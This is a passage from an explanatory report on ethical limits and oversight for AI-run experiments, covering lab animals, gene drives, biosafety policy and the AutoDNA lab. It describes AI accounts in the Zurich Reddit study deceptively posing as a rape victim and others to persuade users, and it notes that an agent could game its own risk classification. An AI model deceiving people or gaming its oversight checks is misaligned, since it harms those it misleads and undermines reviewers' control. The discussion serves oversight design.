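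An experiment can also use too few animals, and if it is too small to answer its question, it harms them for nothing. Exin's comparison used one mouse per model, which is enough to show that an agent can operate the rig but not which therapy works best, because the mice might have differed even on the same therapy. At the effect size in the example, a comparison of three therapies would take at least 48 mice.

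Reduction can also conflict with refinement. The December experiment used only one mouse, but that mouse went through thousands of trials. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) describes it as the same mouse that had received the gene therapy, although La Vie Zine says only that the two experiments are related. If it was the same animal, a committee should weigh the surgery and the three nights together. It should also limit both the number of animals and the trials and hours each one goes through.

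### Can sensors decide when an animal has suffered enough?

A humane endpoint is a sign, chosen in advance, at which staff must treat an animal, remove it from the experiment or kill it painlessly. Losing 20% of body weight is a common one. Without such endpoints, an animal might suffer until it died or the study finished.

Sensors can check on animals more often than people do. UCSF's *rodent survival surgery and anesthesia template instructions* require staff to monitor animals twice on the day of surgery and then at least once a day for the next two days, including weekends. If an animal can get worse at any hour and staff check once a day, an average of 12 hours will pass before anyone notices. A camera or a scale in the cage could raise an alarm within minutes. Sensors also detect some things people miss, such as a seizure that shows up in brain signals but causes no convulsions. Mice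 also tend to hide signs of pain when people are nearby.

Recognising pain is harder than recording weight. In 2018, Tuttle and colleagues trained software on more than 5,700 pictures of white mice, and it classified new pictures as showing pain or no pain with about 94% accuracy. People had scored the training pictures for pain, so the software would probably not recognise pain that people cannot see.

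Even with 94% accuracy, most of the animals the software flags will be fine if few are suffering. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 mice are in serious pain, and that the software correctly classifies 94% of the mice in pain and 94% of the others. It will flag about nine of the ten, along with 59 mice that are fine. This is very useful to a technician, who can examine 68 mice closely instead of glancing at 1,000. But if the software killed every mouse it flagged, it would kill more than six healthy mice for each suffering one.

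It is better to let the software stop the experiment on any animal it flags than to let it kill the animal, since an unnecessary pause does little harm. A trained person should be on call to give pain relief or kill the animal, and if nobody can arrive quickly, the laboratory should not run painful experiments overnight. Letting the software kill mice could spare some of them agony until morning, but it would also kill healthy ones by mistake. Although scientists kill most laboratory mice at the end of a study anyway, healthy mice killed early would need replacing, which means using more animals.

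People should still check the animals every day, because sensors fail. Exin's rig recorded the wrong position for its arm, and a faulty scale could record a healthy weight for a starving mouse. Staff may also notice an infected wound or a strange smell that nobody designed a sensor to detect.

### Animals that might not be able to suffer

Most of these rules do not cover insects, worms, crabs or other invertebrates. The EU and UK rules do cover cephalopods, but the Animal Welfare Act and Public Health Service policy do not. Since 2022, British law has recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient (able to feel pain or pleasure), but scientists still do not need a licence to experiment on them.

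The evidence that insects, cephalopods and crustaceans are conscious is uncertain. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which many scientists and philosophers signed, states that there is at least a realistic possibility that they are. Sceptics point out that an animal can pull away from damage by reflex without feeling anything.

Fruit flies are cheap, small and easy to handle by machine, so an AI-run experiment might use enormous numbers of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that flies can suffer, and that a fly's suffering would matter 1% as much as a mouse's. An experiment on 100,000 flies would then count as much as one on 100 mice. Both percentages are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the right ones. If the chance of suffering were 0.1%, the flies would count as much as one mouse. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a ban on the calculation, but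 it doesn't justify ignoring flies. A committee could still ask for a cap on numbers, and for anaesthesia before injury where practical.

The same uncertainty can arise with mice. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) discusses mice that scientists had genetically modified so that much of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus would not develop. The scientists then filled the space with human neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Nobody can be sure how the transplant changes what such a mouse can feel. An AI system that modified animals' brains from one cycle to the next could change their capacity to suffer, so each such modification should go back to the committee.

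### Could AI models replace the animals?

All the positions described above would favour using a computer model if it could answer the question. Botha (2026) argues in *The algorithm will see you now* that AI will end animal testing for medicines and cosmetics because models can now accurately predict toxicity, organ damage and chemical hazards. The law increasingly allows this change. In December 2022, Congress removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals and let companies submit evidence from alternatives, including computer models. Rise for Animals reports that regulators around the world called for more alternatives to animal testing in October 2026.

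Some AI-led research already does not use animals at an early stage. APPSO describes Robin, a system of several AI agents that looked for treatments for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Researchers tested some of its suggestions outside living bodies.

However, WATTBA reports that Exin's chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, told WIRED that agents will become more reliable if they work directly with laboratory equipment. Models learn mostly from published papers, which tend to leave out failed experiments and the choices researchers made along the way. His claim is plausible, but in neuroscience this approach means using animals now in the hope of better models later. A committee should ask which future experiments the model would replace, and count the animals spared only if the laboratory agrees to give those experiments up.

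A model is most trustworthy for cases similar to those in its data. Toxicity tests are a good candidate for replacement because companies have run the same tests on thousands of chemicals. Tests of a new gene therapy for epilepsy would be harder to replace, since there may be no results from anything similar. Exin's model of the mouse improved every night, but IT之家 reports that Ocana-Santero acknowledged it is still difficult to predict individual responses or the effects of new kinds of stimulus.

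## What limits protect ecosystems?

Permits, biosafety review and environmental impact law protect ecosystems, but each covers only some of the ways an experiment can damage them. No standard committee represents the interests of a forest or a reef. If a modified laboratory mouse escaped and bred with wild mice, an animal committee could ask how the mouse got out, but the committee is not responsible for the wild mice or the owls that eat them.

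Long before AI systems ran experiments, Minteer and Collins (2005) pointed out in *Ecological Ethics* that ecologists had no equivalent of bioethics, an established field with a support network that helps medical researchers make decisions. Perry, Wallace and colleagues (2012), in *Why is Ecological Ethics Necessary?*, still saw little formal guidance for field biologists. In the United States, animal committees have to review a field study of wild animals only if it is invasive, harms the animals or materially changes their behaviour, and there is no such committee for plants.

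The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, goes a little further. Since 2024 it has told researchers to design and conduct studies in ways that avoid or minimise harm to the environment. The earlier version mentioned only how they conducted them. But the declaration is about medical research with human participants, and it gives an ethics committee no method for weighing a polluted stream against a new drug. (China's ethics review rules also cover work that may endanger the environment.)

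### Who approves a release?

In the United States, which agency approves a field experiment depends mostly on what the organism is for. The Department of Agriculture handles engineered organisms that may harm plants. The table shows who would usually approve some other field experiments.

| Experiment | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered mosquitoes that shrink a wild population | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as a pesticide | National authority, under Directive 2001/18 |
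| Engineered bacteria that break down oil | EPA, under chemicals law | National authority, under Directive 2001/18 |
| Engineered mice that resist a disease | FDA, which treats the altered DNA as an animal drug | National authority, under Directive 2001/18 |
| Ordinary fish moved to a new lake | Usually a state wildlife agency | National or regional authority, under nature or fisheries law |

Several bodies may have to approve a field trial. In 2020 the EPA permitted the company Oxitec to test engineered mosquitoes in Florida and Texas. Florida's agriculture department and the local mosquito control board then approved the Florida trial, and releases began in 2021.

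The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, which can include funding a field trial. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option.

The EU directive requires anyone who wants to release an engineered organism for research to submit an environmental risk assessment and wait for written consent. The national authority normally has 90 days to reply and must consult the public. An investigator who later wants to change the release in a way that could affect health or the environment must tell the authority first. As with an ethics committee, a closed loop would be practical only if the authority approved a design space, such as a maximum number of insects at five named sites. The directive's preamble offers a good principle for this, which is to reduce containment and increase scale step by step,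 and only if the earlier steps proved safe.

Most of these rules cover organisms and substances, so an AI system that experimented with fences or grazing on private land might need only the landowner's permission.

### The new American biosafety policy

Laboratory work with dangerous microbes has separate rules, which have changed in the United States. According to NIH's *White House Issues Executive Order on Improving the Safety and Security*, an executive order of May 5, 2025 paused research that could make pathogens or toxins more dangerous and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the policy's release to July 28, 2026, almost 11 months after the deadline.

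*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that has a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or infect new hosts, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Damage to the environment counts as such a consequence, and an agent can qualify by harming any living organism, so a fungus that killed only frogs could be covered. An independent federal body must review work that might fall under the ban, and the review should take no more than 90 days where practicable.

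The policy treats designing an organism differently from making it, which is important for AI-run experiments. It does not prohibit purely computational design of new biological agents, except where it involves countries, institutions or people on a list of concern. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make what the software designed. In a closed loop, a robot could start building a design minutes after the software produced it, so any check has to come between those two steps.

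Investigators must keep evaluating the work. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. When an AI system designs and runs the experiments, someone therefore has to monitor what it is making, since the original proposal may no longer describe it.

The policy has two large gaps. It covers federally funded research, and institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent. It also defines biological agents as microbes, toxins and infectious or transmissible material, so an engineered mosquito or fish would probably fall outside it. The new system isn't fully running yet either. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review bodies, and the 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue guidance and the reviews are in place.

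### What can be harmed, and why it matters

An AI system testing ways to control an invasive snail in a lake might injure individual fish. It might wipe out the lake's population of a native snail, or the whole species if that snail lives nowhere else. It might also disrupt an ecological process such as grazing. If snails no longer eat the algae, the water may turn green.

In *From Environmental to Ecological Ethics*, Minteer and Collins list duties to individual animals and plants, to populations, to ecosystems and to public welfare. They think environmental ethics has explained our general duties to nature quite well but has given ecologists little help with practical problems. Their alternative, ecological ethics, also draws on animal, research and professional ethics, and starts from the cases researchers face.

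People give three main reasons for protecting ecosystems. The first is that they benefit humans, as when lakes supply fish, drinking water and pleasure. These benefits are fairly easy to measure, but this reason gives almost no protection to a snail that nobody uses or has heard of. The second is animal welfare, which covers the suffering of each fish but gives no reason to save a rare orchid unless some animal depends on it. The third is that ecosystems and species have value in themselves. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold defended a version of this view in 1949, judging actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. This view explains why an extinction seems bad even if nobody notices, but ecosystems change all the time, and it is hard to say which changes are bad for something that has no experiences.

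These reasons can conflict. If rats are eating the eggs of a rare seabird on an island, a defender of ecosystems may want to poison the rats, while a defender of animals objects to thousands of slow deaths. Perry and colleagues complain that existing philosophical approaches do not account for all the competing values, which they say include knowledge. No committee will settle this dispute, but the three views agree more often about permanent damage, since losing a species or a clean lake usually harms people and animals too. Irreversible damage is therefore a good place to set a firm limit.

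### Why irreversible harm is different

Harm-benefit analysis normally multiplies each possible harm by its probability and compares the total with the expected benefits. In a drug trial, the harm is limited because only the participants, say 400 people, take the drug and the investigator can stop the trial. If an experiment releases an organism that breeds, the population can grow beyond the number released, and shutting down the AI system that runs the experiment does not remove the organism from the ecosystem.

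Information about a release's effects is also more valuable when the release can't be reversed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of permanent damage. Its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, which is better than no release. But if a year's study would reveal which outcome to expect, the release could go ahead only in the good case. The expected value of waiting would then be 9 minus any losses from the delay, so waiting is better unless those losses exceed 5. If people could easily reverse the release, they could skip the study and find out by trying.

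An accidental escape raises the same problem without anyone deciding to release anything. Say an automated laboratory works with a self-spreading organism, and each run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of letting it out. Over 50,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%

A team doing ten runs a week would need almost a century to reach 50,000 runs, while a robotic laboratory doing 100 a day would need 500 days.

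This calculation resembles the one for panic attacks in a large programme of studies, but there the total number of cases mattered most. With a self-spreading organism, the first escape may do nearly all the damage, so the chance of at least one escape is the figure to control. That chance depends heavily on whether the runs are independent. Suppose the risk comes entirely from a 1% chance that the laboratory's air filter is faulty, and that a faulty filter lets the organism out once in every 1,000 runs. The average risk per run is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of any escape over 50,000 runs is only about 1%, and testing the filter can lower it further.

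To keep the chance of any escape below 1% with independent runs, the risk per run would have to be about 1 in 5 million. Nobody could confirm that by experience, since even showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an escape, by the rule of three used for human trials. A biosafety committee has to rely on engineering instead, particularly a second barrier that fails for different reasons from the first, such as a modification that makes the organism die without a nutrient found only in the laboratory. If the second barrier fails once in every 1,000 times the first one does, the 39% chance of any escape falls to about 0.05%.

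Reviewers who look at one run at a time could easily miss a risk that adds up over many runs. The U.S. Government policy does not count an outcome as a potential result of research if experts consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. Producing a more contagious microbe sounds highly unlikely if the chance is 1 in 100,000 per run. Reviewers should apply the policy's test to the whole series of runs that the software may carry out.

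### Gene drives

Gene drives are the clearest case of an experiment that spreads by itself. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring. A typical gene drive includes a molecular cutter that cuts the matching chromosome at the same place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome, so the parent passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

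Let w be the share of gene copies in the population that are still wild. If the copying always works, mating is random and the drive does not harm its carriers, a parent passes on a wild copy only if both of its own copies are wild. The chance of that is w × w, so in each generation:

next w = w²

If the drive starts at 1% of gene copies, the wild share falls from 99% to 92% after three generations, 72% after five and 8% after eight. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Starting at 0.1% instead only delays the drive, which then needs 12 generations rather than eight to pass 90%. A cap on numbers, which works well for volunteers and mice, therefore gives very little protection here. (Real drives do worse than this, because the copying sometimes fails and resistance can evolve.)

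The main hoped-for use of gene drives is against malaria. Some would shrink the mosquito population, and others would alter the mosquitoes. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports on a project that aims to alter mosquitoes so that they can't carry or transmit the parasite. Ecologists would probably worry less about this approach than about shrinking the population, since the bats and fish that eat mosquitoes would still have that food.

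The World Health Organization's guidance recommends testing modified mosquitoes in stages, from laboratory cages to confined field trials, then open releases of growing size, with monitoring afterwards. Researchers can also begin outdoor releases with insects that carry no gene drive, as Target Malaria, an international research project, did in Burkina Faso. In July 2025 the national biosafety agency and the environmental assessment agency authorised a release. A health research ethics committee and the communities at the field sites also agreed to it. On August 11 the team released about 16,000 males engineered to have almost exclusively male offspring, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

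A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and on August 22 the research ministry ended the project. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the ministry sealed the facilities and planned to destroy the remaining samples. A local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release.

The project had three official approvals and the villagers' agreement, and the government still ended it 11 days after the release. Whether or not the government was right, its order could still have an effect, because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive and their modification should fade from the wild population over a few generations. If they had carried a working drive, sealing the laboratory would not have stopped it from spreading among the mosquitoes outside. Testing in stages therefore left the country able to change its mind. The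 later stage is more difficult because researchers most need to know how a full drive spreads in the wild, and they cannot observe that without letting it spread. Drives that fade out after some generations, or releases on remote islands, would give part of the answer at lower risk.

Consent is also harder, because a village can agree to a release but mosquitoes fly to the next village and across borders. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, argues that cross-border movement is almost inevitable and that this challenges the system under which one country asks another before sending it a modified organism. The international rules are fairly weak. In *Synthetic biology*, a 2018 decision, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised that research and analysis are needed before anyone considers releasing gene drives. In 2024 the parties to the convention's biosafety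 protocol welcomed guidance on assessing the risks, but it is voluntary. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms among the subjects of further decisions in October 2026. The United States has never joined the convention.

### Precaution and its costs

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage. Opponents of gene drives go further and want no releases. They argue that nobody can predict or undo the effects, and that many of the people affected never had a say.

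The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, considered a moratorium based on this argument at its 2025 congress. One version of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), described such engineering as irreversible and its impacts as unforeseeable. Beyond GM, which regrets the result, reports in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that the motion lost by a single vote. Members did adopt a policy on synthetic biology. Revive & Restore, which celebrates the policy, reports in *Innovation Wins* (2025) that 88% voted in favour. According to IUCN (2025), the policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. It calls for case-by-case decisions, a precautionary approach, and the free, prior and informed consent of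 Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The main objection to a ban is that doing nothing can also cause serious and irreversible harm. In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, Fredros Okumu notes that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. Africa had 95% of the global burden, and young children accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths there. Insecticides, medicines and rapid tests are all becoming less reliable. Okumu wants African countries to test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of speculative rumours. If a drive eventually prevented only a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. In terms of the earlier example, the harm from waiting might well be more than 5.

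Okumu is right that a ban on testing would be self-defeating, since critics would go on citing a lack of evidence that the ban itself had caused. Precaution is more convincing as a rule that reversible experiments should come first, and that the irreversible step should be taken only when little more can be learned from them.

The delay before a release shows its effects is a much better argument against letting an AI system decide on releases than against gene drives themselves. A closed loop, in which the system uses each result to choose its next experiment, is useful because it reacts quickly, but an ecosystem may need a whole season to show what a release has done. A system that chose a new release every day would make around 90 more choices before it could see the effect of the first, so people would give up control for almost no benefit. King, who is enthusiastic about automated science,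 would still let laboratory scientists reserve irreversible interventions for human approval. He also wants communities to take part in decisions about experiments that may put them at risk.

### Machines that already act in the wild

Nobody appears to have let an AI system run an open-ended experiment on an ecosystem. So far, the machines that work outdoors mostly carry out people's decisions.

The best known is COTSbot, an underwater robot that engineers at Queensland University of Technology presented in 2015. It looks for crown-of-thorns starfish and kills them by injecting bile salts. The starfish eat coral and can devastate the Great Barrier Reef during outbreaks. The robot navigated and recognised starfish by itself, but for the first trials on living starfish, the engineers planned for a person to confirm each identification before it could inject. People had also decided which species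 to kill, where and how. Research and culling in the marine park need permission from the park authority, which can refuse or set conditions.

Someone has to decide how many starfish to leave, which is harder than recognising them. The species is native to the reef and belongs there in small numbers, so a robot that killed every starfish it found could do harm even if it identified them all correctly.

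Australian conservationists also use the Felixer, a trap that uses sensors to distinguish feral cats from native animals and sprays poison onto the cat's fur, which the cat licks off. Nobody confirms each kill, but staff can first run the trap in a photo-only mode at a site for some weeks and count how often it would have poisoned the wrong animal. Any permit for an AI system that acts outdoors could require a similar trial. It would be inexpensive and would reveal local problems that no test elsewhere could, such as a native animal the size and shape of a cat.

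*Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) presents a far more ambitious idea, a "wildness creator", which is an AI system that would look after a wild place without continuing human direction. It would use sensors and machines to counteract human influences such as pollution or invasive species, and would learn what works. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has built such a system.

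Using an AI system to keep a place wild appeals partly because human influence now reaches almost everywhere, so leaving a place alone no longer keeps it wild. Critics can fairly reply that a forest controlled by a machine is hardly wild either. The more serious problem for research ethics is that the system would learn by trying things, such as removing a plant or diverting a stream, and watching the results. It would therefore be running an experiment with no protocol or end date. It would also need a measure of wildness to aim for. If that were the number of native species, the system might do well by crowding them together as in a zoo.

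Existing law would deal badly with an AI system that runs experiments on an ecosystem. Permits would cover some of the system's actions, such as applying herbicide, but nobody would have to approve the programme as a whole. An agency could reasonably start with a small fenced site, a list of permitted, reversible actions, and a ban on introducing or eliminating any species. The list might grow after a few years of results, but it should never include something like a gene drive, which could spread beyond the fence.

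### Energy and waste

Automated research also does some ordinary environmental damage. King lists the electricity, cooling water and specialised chips that the models use, and the reagents and disposable plastics that the laboratories use. He weighs these against the savings from running fewer, more informative experiments and replacing some with simulations. As with laboratory animals, those savings disappear if people run many more experiments because they are cheaper.

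King suggests that an AI system should take energy, water, scarce materials, hazardous waste and emissions into account when it chooses an experiment. In a system like Auto-Psych, the software could subtract a penalty for each of these from the expected information gain. This would be sensible for plastic and electricity, where using slightly more does slightly more harm. It would work poorly for a release that could eliminate a species, because a large enough expected information gain would always outweigh the penalty.

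## How can an oversight body watch and stop an automated experiment?

A limit on an experiment works only if someone notices when the software breaks it and can stop the work in time. Committees already have the power to monitor and stop research, but they do so through letters, visits and meetings, and an automated laboratory can do a great deal of work in the time these take.

### What committees can do

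The Common Rule allows an ethics committee to review research, suspend it, and observe it, including the consent process, or have a third party observe it. In a hospital, the observer sits in on a consultation. For an online experiment like Auto-Psych's, the observer would take the study as a participant would and read the software's records while the experiment runs.

Animal committees also inspect the premises. If an institution misses the deadline for correcting a significant deficiency, the committee must report this within 15 business days to the Department of Agriculture and any federal agency that funds the work. When an ethics committee suspends a federally funded study, the funding agency must be told promptly. An institution can lose its grant because of these reports, but they don't affect an experiment that is already running.

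A committee can suspend only its approval of an experiment. It doesn't control the equipment, so someone else has to turn its decision into a command. The table shows where that could happen.

| Point in the workflow | Who controls it | How a committee's decision could take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Operator and developer | After a suspension, the operator cuts the model off from equipment and participants | Jobs already sent may continue |
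| Scheduling software | Laboratory | The software refuses any job without a current approval number | A valid number does not prove that the job matches the protocol |
| Instrument | Laboratory staff | Inspectors test the stop button, and staff press it after a suspension | Stopping halfway can itself be dangerous |
| Recruitment platform | Platform company | The platform closes the study when approval lapses | An agent may recruit on a public forum instead |
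| Supplier | Seller of DNA, chemicals or animals | The seller asks for proof of approval before shipping | The laboratory may already have stock |

An animal committee has to meet before it can suspend work, which may take days. The protocol should therefore name a person who can pause the experiment immediately, on suspicion alone. The committee can decide later whether the experiment may restart.

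### 42 studies between meetings

Wehr and colleagues reported that Explore Science's agents needed an average of 17 hours of processing per study. At that rate, a system running without a break could complete about 42 studies in the 30 days between monthly committee meetings. If each study enrolled 288 people, about 12,000 people would take part in that time. Waiting for participants would slow the system down, but running several studies at once would speed it up. Participant payments would total about $190,000, so at many universities the budget would run out before the committee met.

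Chemistry experiments can run much faster. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. The system cut the cost by 40%. It tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

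Making permission expire would be better than meeting more often, since even weekly meetings would leave time for about ten studies between them at Explore Science's rate. A committee could allow five studies or seven days of work, whichever ended first, and the software would then pause unless somebody renewed the permission. If the committee were slow, the experiment would wait, whereas at present it continues. In a drug trial, the pause should stop new people from joining without cutting off treatment for those already taking part.

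### The University of Zurich experiment

None of these powers help much if researchers are free to ignore the committee, as they were at the University of Zurich. Their experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that AI-controlled accounts posted more than a thousand comments to test whether AI could change people's minds.

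Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators, the researchers and the university. The moderators said the experiment's accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

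The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan beforehand. According to Nyfeler, a university spokeswoman cited in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, the committee warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke those rules, and the people they were arguing with did not know they were in an experiment. But the committee's assessments were only recommendations, and Nyfeler said the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project.

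After the moderators complained, the university investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The moderators also wanted the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing important findings would be disproportionate because the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disputed that deceiving and manipulating people without consent could be low-risk. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that participants must be informed of even low risks.

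Reddit had more power than the committee. It banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit also improved its tools for detecting such accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish. These steps all came after the experiment had ended, too late to protect anyone on the forum from it.

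The committee had foreseen the two main problems, so a better-informed committee would probably not have prevented the experiment. It needed the power to make binding decisions and a way to check whether the researchers had complied. In the United States, for example, a university official cannot approve a study covered by the Common Rule if the ethics committee has refused it. The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Coordination is more promising, because stricter review would still produce only a non-binding recommendation. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who ask first, and they would presumably have objected to this study in time.

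### AutoDNA

The Zurich accounts only posted text, but AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives AI agents control of a molecular biology laboratory. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that Wu and colleagues described it in Nature on November 4, 2026.

*刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (网易科技, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that coordinates more than 20 types of laboratory instrument. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a planning agent divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, manage reagents, design the procedure, write code for the instruments and operate them. The agents do not need to know how each machine works inside, because they see a short list of what it can do, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette. They use the results to improve the next attempt.

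In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a sentence in DNA and recovered it exactly. The agents made and sequenced 78 strands, and the work took 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours. In another demonstration, the agents improved a method of making DNA with enzymes until the average yield per step reached 97.8%, about what human experts had achieved. AutoDNA also detected the African swine fever virus with a commercial kit and found a cancer-related mutation in a clinical sample.

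In the enzyme work, people did not define the full range of conditions in advance, because the agents could explore buffers, detergents, timings and concentrations as they went. That is useful when only a tube of DNA is at stake. An ethics committee could not approve the same arrangement for an experiment on people, because it would have no defined range of conditions to examine.

The laboratory still needed staff. During the eight-day run, they cleared waste, replaced buffer and tubes, and added 108 pipette tips, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026) and 网易科技. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) adds that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. None of the demonstrations involved manipulating cells or animals.

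AutoDNA runs code in a simulation before the code reaches an instrument. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks the settings and labware positions. In one case, it caught code that would have measured a sample's fluorescence before the container was in the machine.

Turner quotes three scientists on whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubts it, because someone who sets up an operation is then out of the loop and "can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress. James Zou of Stanford, who wrote a commentary on the paper, distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity and wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before carrying them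 out.

Lucks's criticism seems fair. People were in the laboratory for much of the run, but someone refilling pipette tips isn't checking what the agents are doing with them. Chen largely concedes the point, since the reply lists what the laboratory would need. Zou's distinction matters most for a committee, because a laboratory could easily offer a simulation as proof that its experiments are safe. A procedure for making a dangerous toxin could pass such a simulation, as long as every container was in the right place.

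### Screening experiments before they run

In pre-execution screening, software or a person assesses whether an experiment should be done at all. They check that the user has permission, that the proposal fits the approved design space, and that the materials and expected product are safe for that laboratory. The software can then sort proposals by risk, so that people spend their time on the few that need it. The table shows one possible scheme.

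| Proposed experiment | Who authorises it |
|---|---|
| Small variation on approved work | Nobody, but the software records it |
| Close to a limit, or uses a material for the first time | One trained person |
| Irreversible, or could injure someone if it failed | Two people, one of them from outside the project |
| Outside the design space | The committee |

An agent that proposes an experiment should not choose the experiment's risk class, because a lower class would let the agent reach its goal sooner.

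Turner argues that laboratories should test the complete system, including whether the screening detects and correctly classifies risky experiments before they run. A committee could ask for the results. If the screening caught all of 300 realistic test proposals, its true miss rate would probably be below 1%, by the same calculation as for harm in volunteers. That rate would be acceptable for a wrong buffer but not for a pathogen. Keeping the necessary materials out of the building is a more reliable safeguard against the worst hazards.

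Suppliers provide another check, since many companies that make DNA to order already screen what their customers ask for. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how the United States is moving from voluntary screening towards legal requirements, with support from both parties and the industry. A supplier can refuse an order even if the customer's own committee has missed a problem. But AutoDNA makes DNA itself, so a laboratory like it needs an equivalent check on its synthesiser.

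### Does it help if a person approves every step?

AutoDNA carried out an operation about every 64 seconds for more than eight days. Nobody could have reviewed each one properly before approving it, and a reviewer would rarely have learned anything from a request to move four microlitres of liquid.

Prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, provides evidence of what happens when people face a long stream of routine decisions. A 2006 review of studies by Van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but people who see mostly irrelevant warnings get into the habit of dismissing them.

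Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, affects experts too. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. An approver who sees an agent's confident explanation next to its proposal is in much the same position.

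The Zurich researchers checked every comment. There were about a thousand over several months, perhaps ten a day, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why they let through a false claim of rape. They were looking for harmful content and evidently did not count the deception as a harm. They also wanted the study to succeed. Someone from outside the team with a written list of what the accounts must not claim would have been a much better check, even if they had read only a tenth of the comments.

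Human approval can work when the decisions are few and the approver can see what is at stake. The vet who approved each irreversible step of Exin's mouse surgery, for example, was an expert watching one animal for about an hour. In longer experiments, a laboratory could test the approver by occasionally adding an unacceptable proposal to the queue, with a block to make sure it never runs. Airport security software tests screeners in a similar way, by sometimes inserting a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag. An approver who approves several of these test proposals needs a rest, more training or fewer proposals.

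### Logs and audits

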